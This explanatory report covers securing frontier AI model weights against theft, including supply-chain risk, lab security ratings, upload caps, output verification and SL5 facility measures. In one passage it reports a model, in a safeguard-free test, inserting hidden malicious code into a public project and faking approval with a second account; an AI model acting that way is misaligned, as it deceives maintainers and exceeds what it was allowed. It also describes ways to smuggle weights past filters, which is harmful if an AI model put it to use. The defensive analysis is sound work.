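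An AI company depends on its suppliers' security but doesn't control it. It buys chips, networking equipment and cloud services, and builds its own programs on code written by outsiders. RAND scores attacks through equipment, services and outside code at 4 for OC3 and 5 for both classes of state operation. At SL3, it expects a company to monitor and secure its full supply chain, including the air conditioners. No company can inspect all of that itself, and each supplier has suppliers of its own.

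Suppliers can have many staff who are hard to vet. According to ai.rud.is, roughly 50,000 people worked on Anthropic's models through human feedback vendors, and only the vendors vetted them. In April 2026, workers at outside data-labeling firms used a weakness in a data collection platform to get a digital key to several models. One was Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had kept from general release. The workers could access it for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and says that nobody reached the weights.

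The contractors could send requests to the models, as customers do, but this access is much more limited than being able to copy the weights. A cloud provider may pose a more serious risk because the weights are stored on its machines. Some of its administrators may have as much practical access to them as the AI company's own engineers, even though the AI company does not hire, supervise or dismiss these administrators. SL4's confidential computing is partly an answer to this problem.

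### What AI does to the cost of an attack

RAND marked seven of its 38 attack vectors as likely to change very rapidly: all five AI-specific ones, tricking people, and cracking passwords. It did not mark finding new software flaws, which it scored at 1 for amateurs and 2 for lone professionals. Tests from 2026 suggest those two scores are now out of date, at least for an attacker who can use a leading model without its safeguards.

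The clearest evidence comes from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and tests whether AI models can break into them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI range that simulated a small, weakly defended network. A much harder range, Zero Energy, had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 1, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every run they completed. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt.

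GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI put the model's median cost at $168 per run. RAND's definition of an amateur operation allows several days of one person's time and a budget of up to $1,000, which would cover five runs at that cost. The model also supplies the expertise that RAND assumed an amateur would lack.

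The test conditions favored the attacker. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, which would normally block many of the requests involved. No defenders were watching the network or responding to the intrusion. A setup error also gave the models more starting access than intended. In a real company, a security team might notice the attack in its first hour and stop it, and a thief would still have to get terabytes of weights out. The result is strong evidence that AI can find its way through a hardened network cheaply, but it doesn't measure how likely an AI-assisted theft of weights would be.

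Models have also attempted attacks through outside code. In late July 2026 AISI ran another challenge 122 times with several models, again without the usual safeguards but with access to the live internet. ai.rud.is reports that ten runs led to unsanctioned actions against real targets. In the most serious, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 offered a public software project a useful fix with malicious code hidden inside, and used a second account to make it look as if someone else had approved the change. Attacks through outside code require this kind of patient deception, and the model attempted it without a human planning the steps.

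Criminals are already using weaker models. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes attackers using its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic concludes that AI lets attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. It found no malicious activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, and says their safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks. The report covers only misuse that Anthropic detected on its own service, so it provides little evidence about attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers.

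Much therefore depends on who can get a strong model without safeguards. A writer at ai.rud.is thinks GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, already equals Mythos 5. If so, Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos 5 delay attackers very little. Attackers could also get such a model by stealing a frontier model's weights, and could then use it to attack its developer or the developer's competitors.

AI helps less with some routes. A model can draft a convincing message to an employee, but it can't carry a drive past a guard, and a bribe still takes money and a person willing to accept it. Defenders can also use the same models to search their own systems for flaws, and they have the advantage of being able to read all their own code. But fixing a flaw often takes longer than finding it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organizations to reassess their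 resilience now.

### How well OpenAI and Anthropic guard their weights

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter for the rating. The reviews also warned that the companies' most advanced models could be catastrophically misused if stolen. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

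Accounts differ slightly on the rating. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) also gives it as "at or just below" level three (SL3), while Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) puts both companies below SL3. The difference matters because a company just below SL3 may have a gap that a criminal gang or a disgruntled engineer could use. Security at either level would give little protection against an intelligence agency.

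Brianna Rosen, who once served on the White House National Security Council and has studied how both companies protect themselves, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs could do much more and that somebody should require them to. Neuberger is not entirely independent of RAND's security scale, since RAND thanks her among the experts who contributed to its 2024 study.

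Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews, saying that RAND had conducted them without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to a precise rating, because many SL3 requirements, such as independent layers of security and restricted interfaces to the weights, can't be seen from outside. But a reviewer without access could miss an unpatched server or a forgotten copy of the weights as well as a good defense, so the lack of access doesn't by itself show that the rating was too low.

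Anthropic agrees with the reviews on the larger point. Its August risk report describes security under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the company's own standard, which is not the same as RAND's SL3. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic aims the standard at cybercriminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, or states using new chains of previously unknown flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, is currently secure against those attackers.

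Anthropic narrowed this standard in May 2025, the month it first deployed models under it. The earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, according to Anthropic's record of policy changes. "Sophisticated" here refers mainly to access rather than skill. It covers employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights, and who are therefore best placed to steal them. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is meant to stop insiders, including senior members of the research team. A company that defends only to Anthropic's standard would have trouble claiming to meet all of SL3, regardless of how much an outside reviewer could see.

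The August report also lists ten security controls, including limits on outgoing bandwidth, approval by two people for access to weights, hardware security keys, and a rule that only approved programs may run. Staff with powerful cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour, and the network rejects privileged operations from unapproved locations. Several of these match RAND's requirements for SL2 and SL3. The bandwidth limits resemble a measure RAND first asks for at SL4, though RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit so that an intruder with administrator rights can't remove it.

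Outsiders can't tell how well these controls work, because Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten and did not say which six. There is a reasonable case for hiding weaknesses from attackers.

Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect, for three reasons. It is adding computers at several providers, some of which have less mature security than others. It also thinks models are improving faster than defenses. Finally, it is making it harder to extract a model's abilities in other ways, by checking customers more closely and by rewriting some of the model's visible reasoning so that it is less useful for distillation. These measures make stealing the weights relatively more attractive to somebody who wants the model without its safeguards.

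OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Former intelligence staff should know which of RAND's more exotic routes for stealing weights are realistic. The hiring shows that the companies take state espionage seriously, but it doesn't show what level their defenses have reached, and new staff need time to change how a company works.

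The December ratings don't cover Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic's statement that nobody meets the bar for defending against states applies to them too, but Anthropic is a competitor and can't see inside their systems. RAND wrote in its 2026 study of algorithmic insights that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at its lower security levels, because these follow ordinary industry practice. This is a cautious guess about the easier levels, and it doesn't suggest that any of the three could stop a determined state.

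### Have spies already got in?

Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, claimed in 2025 that spies had already penetrated the leading AI labs. "Penetrated" could mean that a foreign agency had an informant on the staff who passed on gossip and plans, had hidden access to the office network, or had copied the weights. An agency could easily have such an informant without coming close to copying the weights.

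The public evidence doesn't establish any of these at a particular company. Prosecutors have not alleged, for example, that a foreign government directed the OpenAI engineer arrested over a hidden recording device. The chief executive of Strider, which sells intelligence about state espionage, says foreign spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. He is in a position to know about attempts, but he also profits when companies worry about them, and his statement doesn't show that any attempt succeeded.

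The December reviews make Gladstone's claim more believable but don't prove it, because they cover how easily a state could get in, not whether one has. If the companies can't reliably stop a state, and several states have strong reasons to try, then some successful intrusion or recruitment over the past few years is quite likely. RAND's list of government agencies and technology companies that suffered severe breaches also supports this conclusion.

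Gladstone may be right that foreign intelligence services have sources inside the labs, but that gives little reason to believe they also have the models. To steal the weights, an intruder would have to reach a small number of guarded servers and remove a very large file, and public evidence that anyone has done so is lacking.

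## Can limits on outgoing data keep the weights inside a data center?

A thief who breaks in over a network usually has to send the weights out over a network too. An outgoing data limit, also called an egress or upload limit, caps how much data can leave a data center in a given time. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 GB leaves, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, however they got in. Emails, passwords and source code are small enough to send out in seconds or minutes, but a frontier model takes up terabytes.

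A device that counts outgoing bits is much simpler to build and check than the software that runs a model. But it is hard to set the cap on outgoing data low enough to stop a thief without cutting off paying customers.

### How long a theft would take

The minimum time needed to steal a file is its size divided by the rate at which data can leave. One terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, takes about 2.2 hours to send at 1 gigabit per second, but 1,000 days under a cap of 1 GB a day. That cap averages about 93 kilobits per second, less than twice the speed of a 1990s dial-up modem.

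| Size of the file | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 GB a day | At 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 TB | 1.1 hours | 5 days | 1.4 years |
| 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 10 days | 2.7 years |
| 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 20 days | 5.5 years |
| 20 TB | 44 hours | 200 days | 55 years |

A slow theft also gives the company more time to notice. Suppose the security team has an independent 1% chance each day of detecting an intruder. The chance that the intruder stays hidden for T days is 0.99ᵀ, which is 90% for 10 days, 13% for 200 days and less than one in 20,000 for 1,000 days. Real detection is less regular, because an intruder who finds a blind spot may go unnoticed for years. Even then, the model may be too old to be worth stealing by the time the whole file has been copied.

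### Why customers make a low cap difficult

A popular service sends out a lot of data. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) cites a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes per word, that is 600 GB a day. If all of it left through one connection capped at that amount, a thief who controlled the whole connection could take a terabyte in less than two days. Images and video make the problem worse, since a 1.5 MB image uses as much data as 250,000 words.

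A thief couldn't use the whole connection, because customers would complain if their answers stopped arriving. The thief would have to add extra traffic, which might stand out, or hide stolen data inside real answers, which would limit how much could be sent. Even a loose cap therefore slows a theft somewhat, though the delay depends on how well the company can spot hidden data.

### Greenblatt's proposal

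Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argued that a company could shrink its legitimate output to less than the size of the model. A cap on outgoing data could then be so low that even an intruder with full control of the servers couldn't get the weights out.

Greenblatt first estimated how much a model writes over its lifetime. A developer that expected to run its best model on far more text than it was trained on would usually do better to spend more on training a better model. He therefore expected a model to process at most 100 times as many tokens in use as in training, and perhaps fewer than in training. Under the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, a 2022 finding about how to spend a training budget efficiently, a developer trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. The number of tokens the model writes should then be within a few orders of magnitude of its number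 of parameters, and might be about the same. Many of the tokens a model processes are prompts, which customers send in and which don't need to be sent back out.

He then proposed compressing the answers, as follows.

1. The company divides its service between an inner data center, which holds the weights, and an outer one, which communicates with customers. Both have a copy of a weaker model that the company could afford to lose.
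2. The outer center gives each request an ID and passes it inward, with a random seed that fixes the element of chance in the answer.
3. The strong model writes its answer in the inner center.
4. The inner center uses the weak model's predictions to compress the answer, and sends out the compressed version with the ID.
5. The outer center rebuilds the full answer with its own copy of the weak model and sends it to the customer.

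The compression method, arithmetic coding, uses few bits for text that is easy to predict. A token to which the weak model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of 93% takes about 0.1 bits and one with a probability of 0.1% takes about 10. The company could lower the average by training the weak model to imitate the strong one, and by training the strong one to write shorter and more predictable answers.

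Greenblatt thought an average of 0.1 bits per token was plausible, though he called himself "radically uncertain". Fabien Roger tested the idea for him with small open-weight models and got below 1 bit per token. Larger models did better, but reaching 0.1 bits looked unlikely without further measures, such as training the strong model to be predictable.

The company could also keep some of the output inside, such as the model's intermediate reasoning and rejected drafts, which customers rarely need to see. Researchers who use the model heavily could work on servers next to the inner center, with a separate cap on the data leaving those servers. To enforce the caps, several independent devices would count the bits on the outgoing cable. Even if every counter failed, the cable would be too slow to carry the weights out in a reasonable time.

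### The arithmetic for GPT-6

Greenblatt applied the scheme to a hypothetical GPT-6. He assumed that GPT-4's weights compress to 1 TB and that each new generation is ten times larger, which makes GPT-6 100 TB. If it wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the world's 8 billion people, it would produce 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens. At 0.1 bits per token, that is 8 × 10¹³ bits, or 10 TB. A thief who controlled every outgoing bit would therefore get a tenth of the weights.

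The books were only meant to suggest an enormous amount of text, but he got a similar figure from Altman's claim. If GPT-4 generated a tenth of OpenAI's words and output grew tenfold with each generation, GPT-6 would generate about 2 × 10¹⁴ tokens in six months.

The result depends heavily on the assumed compression and model size. At 1 bit per token, which is closer to what Roger measured, the books take up 100 TB, as much as the model. If the model is only 2 TB, even the well-compressed books take up as much space as five copies of it. OpenAI has not published GPT-6's size, but after Greenblatt wrote, developers focused more on smaller models that reason at length before answering. A smaller file is easier to steal, though the company can keep most of the reasoning inside the data center.

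Greenblatt gave the scheme about a 25% chance of ensuring, relatively cheaply, that attackers could not extract the weights without getting past the data center's physical security. He gave compression and upload limits about a 60% chance of being a useful defense, even without a strong guarantee. Both figures are personal guesses. He said he was not a security expert, had spent 30 to 50 hours thinking about and discussing the idea, and had not asked experts to review the essay.

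### Objections from readers

One commenter argued that a thief could spread the stolen data over many conversations. At 10 million conversations a month, each carrying 128 stolen bytes, a 0.64 TB model would take 500 months to leak (the commenter wrote 550). At a billion a month, it would take five months. Greenblatt replied that the method depends on total output being comparable to the size of the weights.

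The commenter's objection is strong against a service that sends plain text, but much weaker against the full proposal. A 500-token answer takes up about 6 bytes at 0.1 bits per token and about 63 bytes at 1 bit per token, so it is too small to hold 128 stolen bytes at either rate.

Another commenter asked about the company's own staff, who may run thousands of automated tests and download all the results, or copy server logs to their laptops for analysis. Greenblatt agreed that employees could account for a large share of outgoing data, but he thought the total would still be manageable if the company restricted very large downloads and moved heavy users to the neighboring servers. Working there would be less convenient for researchers than working on their own computers.

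He also raised two problems himself. An intruder could leave the weights in place and secretly run the model on the company's own chips, which he considered much less harmful than theft but still potentially a huge problem. An intruder could also compress the weights before sending them.

### Anthropic's limits

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as one of more than 100 security measures for Claude Opus 4. These controls limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If unusual traffic suggests a theft, security systems can block that traffic. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that getting the weights out undetected would be very difficult, even for a thief who had seriously compromised the company's systems. It did not say the limits were already that low, and it wrote that the first version of its new protections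 as a whole would ["almost certainly not be perfect"](#).

 Anthropic added that it hoped to "rapidly learn, iterate, and debug it".

To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its internal systems and why. It says this also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

The limits were still in place in 2026. In its April risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable", but it did not claim that they would prevent it. The wording confirms that at least some of the company's models are several terabytes. Anthropic has not said publicly how low the cap is, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

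### How far answers can shrink

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, tests several ways to compress a model's answers. Two of its five authors work at Anthropic. On a large collection of real chatbot conversations, a small general-purpose model compressed the text to 18% of its original size. Versions of that model trained further on particular topics reached 9%, which is about 1.4 bits per token, or roughly 14 times the figure Greenblatt hoped for. This doesn't fully test his proposal, because the model that wrote the answers had not been trained to be predictable.

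Another method is based on the game Twenty Questions. Claude Haiku, a small model, attempts a problem and then writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution. Claude Opus, a larger model, answers them, and Haiku revises its work. Only the ten answers, at one bit each, have to leave the protected data center. Of the problems that Haiku had failed and a larger model had solved, Haiku corrected between 23% and 72% on easier tests and between 7% and 38% on harder ones.

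Haiku achieved most of this improvement without Opus. When Haiku answered its own questions, it corrected 19% of the grade-school math problems, compared with 23% when Opus answered. On short programming tasks the figures were 36% and 38%, and on competition math Haiku did better alone. Opus helped most clearly in geometry, where the share corrected rose from 28% to 37%. Opus could also see the correct answer when it replied, which it couldn't do with a real customer's question. The experiment gives little reason to think that ten bits can replace a strong model's full answer.

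The table below shows the effect each method would have on a service that sends a billion 500-token answers a day. The last column assumes a thief can use every outgoing bit, and the figures exclude IDs and other overhead.

| How answers leave | Bits per answer | Data per day | Time for 1 TB to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 16,000 | 2 TB | 12 hours |
| Compressed at 1.4 bits per token | 700 | 88 GB | 11 days |
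| Compressed at 0.1 bits per token | 50 | 6 GB | 160 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 10 | 1.25 GB | 800 days |

The compression that researchers have measured on ordinary conversations therefore delays a theft from this service by only days. It is also difficult in practice, because the sender and receiver must get exactly the same predictions from the weak model. Small rounding differences between computers can change those predictions, and a single mismatch can garble the rest of an answer.

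### Checking what leaves

A company can also check whether its outgoing text consists of the model's answers. One of Greenblatt's commenters suggested blocking any text that a small, secret model finds improbable. Greenblatt objected that the filter couldn't judge well-compressed data, because it looks random. The commenter replied that the filter could run before compression, which works only if an intruder can't tamper with the filter. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes such filters as a simple first defense that a skilled attacker can evade by making the stolen data read like ordinary text.

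One proposal for detecting data hidden in a model's answers is to generate some of those answers again. The company records each prompt, the answer and the random seed used to generate it. A separate, isolated server then reruns a random sample of the prompts on a trusted copy of the model. With the same seed, the model should choose almost exactly the same tokens, with occasional differences caused by rounding. A thief who hides data in an answer has to change some of its tokens, and must either risk detection or keep the changes within the small variation that rounding could explain.

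Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues tested the check on open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, it left a thief less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity to carry hidden data, with a false alarm rate below 1%. For a service that sends out 1 TB a day, this would raise the minimum time to steal a 1 TB model from about one day to more than 200.

That is a bigger improvement than the measured compression achieves, and customers still get the original answers. But it holds only if the checking server and the records are secure, the thief can't predict which answers the server will check, and no data can leave by another route. The checking server also needs its own copy of the weights, which the company must protect.

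In an October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic said it had built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. While building it, Anthropic added digital signatures to all its internal token traffic to detect tampering, and has used them to find one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic has not published a detection rate for the prototype, so the 200-fold figure still comes only from much smaller models in a research setting.

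### Models that stay inside

A cap on outgoing data is easier to set when a model has few outside customers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for stopping the most capable states, makes a cap one of its central measures. It was written for a nonprofit task force, with contributions from senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. The standard is mainly for a company whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself. Such a model could be worth more for the research it does inside the company than for the answers the company sells.

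Under the draft, the weights stay in a "weight enclave", an isolated part of the network in a single building. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so the cap holds even if nobody notices the theft. Data-heavy work moves into the enclave. For example, the protected model might send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside would carry out.

Under the draft, each company would set its own cap based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. Thiergart and colleagues say the approach assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. They say a company needs other controls if that assumption is false.

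### What a cap doesn't stop

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that weights can be compressed far more than standard practice suggests, which could shorten a theft from months to days. Under a cap of 1 GB a day, a thief who can make a 1 TB file ten times smaller needs 100 days to send it out instead of 1,000. A company's cheaper models are also harder to protect with a cap, because their files are smaller and they often generate much more text.

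A model's weights may be held at several sites, and each site needs its own cap on outgoing data. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic listed Claude Opus 4.6 as available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as its own. A thief can choose the site with the loosest cap or take a different part of the file from each site. With access to ten sites, each capped at 1 GB a day, a thief could copy a one-terabyte file in 100 days.

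Companies also have good reasons to move weights between sites, such as sending a newly trained model to the data centers that will serve it. Training one model across several sites requires frequent large transfers. Thiergart and colleagues propose sending anything above the cap on encrypted drives, but acknowledge that this may make training across distant sites infeasible. Shipping drives also gives staff a legitimate reason to carry the weights.

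Someone has to raise the cap on outgoing data when traffic grows or a new product needs more. If software enforces the cap, anyone with administrator rights can raise it, which is why RAND asks for hardware limits. Anthropic describes its controls as "network-level restrictions" and doesn't say whether hardware enforces them.

A network cap does not stop someone from copying the weights to a portable drive and walking out. Greenblatt's 25% estimate excluded this case. He suggested a building with one entrance, searches of everyone who leaves, and maintenance staff who work in groups of five and watch each other.

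A cap of 1 GB a day would delay the theft of a terabyte for years, but it would barely slow the theft of source code or research notes. At that rate, sending out 60 MB of code would take less than an hour and a half.

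## Could a company hold off a determined state for years?

SL5 is meant to resist top-priority operations by the most capable states. Such an operation might involve 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. They would also have the state's spies, intercepted communications and legal protection. The reviews that Faisal describes put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, far short of SL5.

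The most detailed plan for SL5 is the 2026 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which builds on RAND's 2024 list of measures. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips, so a company that followed all of it would still need many ordinary controls.

| Requirement | Route it closes | Does it work at frontier scale today? |
|---|---|---|
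| A network with no outside connections | Remote hacking | Probably for internal use, but not for a public service |
| Few copies of the weights | Theft of a forgotten or poorly guarded copy | Yes at one site, with more difficulty across several cloud providers |
| Approval by several people for each transfer | A lone insider or a hijacked account | Yes |
| Guarded, shielded buildings | Thumb drives, break-ins, planted devices, eavesdropping | Unproven for a frontier data center |
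| Screened and monitored staff | Bribery, extortion, spies who apply for jobs | Partly, because companies lack a government's powers to investigate |
| Vetted hardware | Tampering before delivery | Partly, because nobody can inspect every component |
| Confidential computing | Administrators or intruders who control a server | Partly, because current chips leave gaps |

### An isolated network

Under the draft, researchers work on an air-gapped network, and the weight enclaves sit inside it behind a second boundary. Only code that staff have tested and digitally signed can run in an enclave, and nobody can write and run code there interactively. AI models may run their experiments in confined areas of the wider network.

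That network can link several buildings. Traffic between them passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one company's product doesn't expose the data. Thiergart and colleagues are still unsure whether any long-distance link can withstand an attack by a state.

OpenAI's o3 runs on a classified network at Los Alamos, so a finished frontier model can be isolated. Developing a new model is harder because data and code have to keep coming in. Under the draft, this material waits in a separate staging area while software and human reviewers check it for hidden attacks, such as poisoned training data. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening doesn't stop sophisticated attackers.

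Attackers can also get across an air gap. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, reached machines with no internet connection. It used at least four previously unknown software flaws, according to RAND. But getting a small program into an isolated network is much easier than getting terabytes out, so isolation protects better against theft than against sabotage.

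A company can't isolate a model completely and also sell access to it online. RAND exempted weights in production use from full isolation and called for more research on how to protect them. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) listed as an open question whether a company could keep running models for users at all under SL5. The draft standard avoids this problem by focusing on models that a company uses internally.

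### What would stop a thumb drive

Several of RAND's defenses against an employee with a thumb drive start at SL3. The company keeps the weights in a small number of centrally managed places, and researchers can't make their own copies. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve each new full copy. Engineers who need unrestricted access to the weights work on an isolated computer with its USB and wireless connections disabled, in a room where no one may bring in or take out storage devices.

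SL5 adds stricter control of the building. Under the draft, everyone enters through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Two authorized people must be present at all times, and anyone without the highest staff rating needs an escort. Phones, cameras and microphones are banned, and technicians remove or disable the wireless parts of all equipment.

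An engineer who got a drive in anyway and found a working port should be able to copy only encrypted data. The drives the company would use for large transfers would also be encrypted, so a thief who took one would need the key as well, which makes the key a target too.

Many of these rules come from American standards for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Such a room has no windows unless safety codes require them, and its walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier. Guards must respond to an alarm within five or fifteen minutes, depending on how staff store the material inside.

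Server racks that handle protected models also need shielding that cuts radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. A spy probably couldn't read terabytes of weights from stray emissions, but an encryption key may be only a few hundred bits long.

Governments have long used rooms like these, but it is unclear how well the rules for them carry over to a huge data center full of AI chips. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how much shielding the racks need or how to separate shared power and cooling systems. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, writes in the 2025 essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a top-priority state operation.

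Inspection is another weakness, because under the draft a company's own security chief or site manager certifies that the building meets the standard. Thiergart and colleagues themselves question whether this gives meaningful assurance, and the certifier has an obvious conflict of interest when a launch or a training run depends on the result.

### Screened staff

The draft assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels. All staff fill in a form modeled on the SF-86, the long questionnaire for U.S. security clearance applicants. For the top two levels, investigators also interview the applicant and people who know them. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From the third level up, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From the fourth level up, they must also give notice of travel. The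 fifth level adds restrictions that continue after the person leaves the company.

Sensitive operations on the weights need two people, at least one of them from the highest level. A foreign agency would have to recruit or deceive both, but it would also know that only a small group was worth approaching. Nevo says in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* that the strictest rules would apply only to small groups working directly on frontier models, because most work in a lab doesn't require reading the weights.

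A company can't search intelligence files or compel a bank to explain an applicant's finances. Thiergart and colleagues think companies may need government help with vetting, through classified contracts or a new law. They also say privacy laws in California and Illinois may make it harder to monitor staff.

Even a government's vetting can fail. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for electronic spying, had cleared Edward Snowden before he leaked its documents in 2013. AI Frontiers reports that the agency then began requiring two authorized people to sign off on high-risk tasks. Such a rule is needed partly because vetting doesn't catch everyone.

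### Chips that keep the weights encrypted

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing is meant to protect them while they are decrypted. Each chip leaves the factory with a secret identity key that the rest of the server can't read. When the chip starts up, it signs a record of the software it has loaded, and the company checks this record before sending the chip anything sensitive. The weights arrive encrypted. The chip blocks the rest of the server from its memory, decrypts the weights there, and encrypts its results before sending them out.

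RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a valuable next step, but in mid-2024 RAND considered it not yet ready for production. Commercial chips now offer part of it. SL5 would require the AI chip to enforce memory protection alone, but on Nvidia's Blackwell chips that protection also depends on the server's main processor. Manufacturers also don't claim to resist physical attacks, and a state might well get hold of a machine.

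Approved software can leak weights too. RAND gives the example of code that reads a single weight by its position. One use reveals almost nothing, but an engineer who runs it for every position gets the whole model. To prevent this, the chip could accept operations only in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Another possible fix is to combine operations into larger fixed units and verify that none of them leaks weights. It is unclear whether either fix is practical for the training and research that frontier companies do.

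The company OPAQUE has published a standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, meant to lock weights to approved hardware. But its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026). The demonstration shows how such a check could work but provides little evidence that the check would survive an attack.

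All this relies on chips that nobody has altered. An attacker who modified a chip during manufacture could bypass every other protection on it. Under the draft, the company tests a sample of chips before accepting a delivery and inspects critical parts, for example with X-rays. Sampling is good at finding a fault that affects a whole batch but poor at finding a few altered chips. If 10 chips in a delivery of 100,000 are bad and the company tests 1,000 at random, it has about a 10% chance of testing even one bad chip, and it might not recognize the alteration if it did.

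### How long SL5 would take and what it would cost

The often-repeated figure of five years comes from *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024), a February 2024 talk by Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the nonprofit Palisade Research and was previously on Anthropic's security team. He said RAND's interim report suggested that some of the necessary research might take as long as five years, but that he didn't know enough to judge whether this was right. Five years from the talk would be early 2029. Ladish also guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but warned that he had no well-calibrated estimate.

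He was still fairly optimistic, because he thought SL5 required a lot of engineering but no new fundamental science. RAND likewise left out measures that depended on novel research or might prove impossible.

Nevo's 2025 essay proposes a two-to-three-year national sprint led by the White House. The government would first study whether a highly secure AI data center is feasible. It would then build small pilot sites that could run finished models but not train new ones, followed by full-scale sites. The government would own these and run them with companies, much as it does its national laboratories. Nevo estimates that the full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. He doesn't say when they would open or how much the accompanying work on software, chips and staff screening would cost.

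The sprint is meant to make SL5 available in case the country needs it, without requiring companies to adopt it immediately. The SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit group behind the draft standard, has the same goal. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads it, hoped to give American companies that option within three years. The March 2026 draft targets 2028 or 2029, after which a company should be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Neither Thiergart nor the draft gives a cost.

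These dates all fall near the end of the decade, but they are not independent estimates. Ladish relied on RAND, Nevo led RAND's study, and the task force uses RAND's scale. All three also want more security work and assume it starts right away. A working prototype would be better evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists prototypes for whole clusters of chips among the group's planned results.

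Chip makers have to include security features before they finalize a design, and a shielded data center takes years to plan and build. A company that waits until its model is obviously valuable enough for a state to make stealing it a top priority will have to protect it with the chips and buildings it already has.

### How the risk adds up over time

RAND's definition of SL5 doesn't include a probability or a time frame. One commenter on an online forum wanted security under which a top-priority Chinese effort would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing to steal the weights within two years, and thought SL5 roughly corresponded to that.

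Suppose the company faces the same risk of theft each month, however long it has already held out. If s is the chance of holding out for two years, the chance of holding out for t years is s^(t/2). An 80% chance of lasting two years then implies a 0.8^2.5, or about 57%, chance of lasting five, and a 90% chance implies about 77%. To have a 90% chance of lasting five years, the company would need about a 96% chance of lasting two.

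The five-year result depends heavily on the assumption that the rate is constant. The table keeps the commenter's two-year figure and varies how the rate changes from year to year.

| Chance of no theft after | Rate halves each year | Constant rate | Rate doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 80–90% | 80–90% | 80–90% |
| 3 years | 77–88% | 72–85% | 59–78% |
| 5 years | 75–87% | 57–77% | 10–34% |

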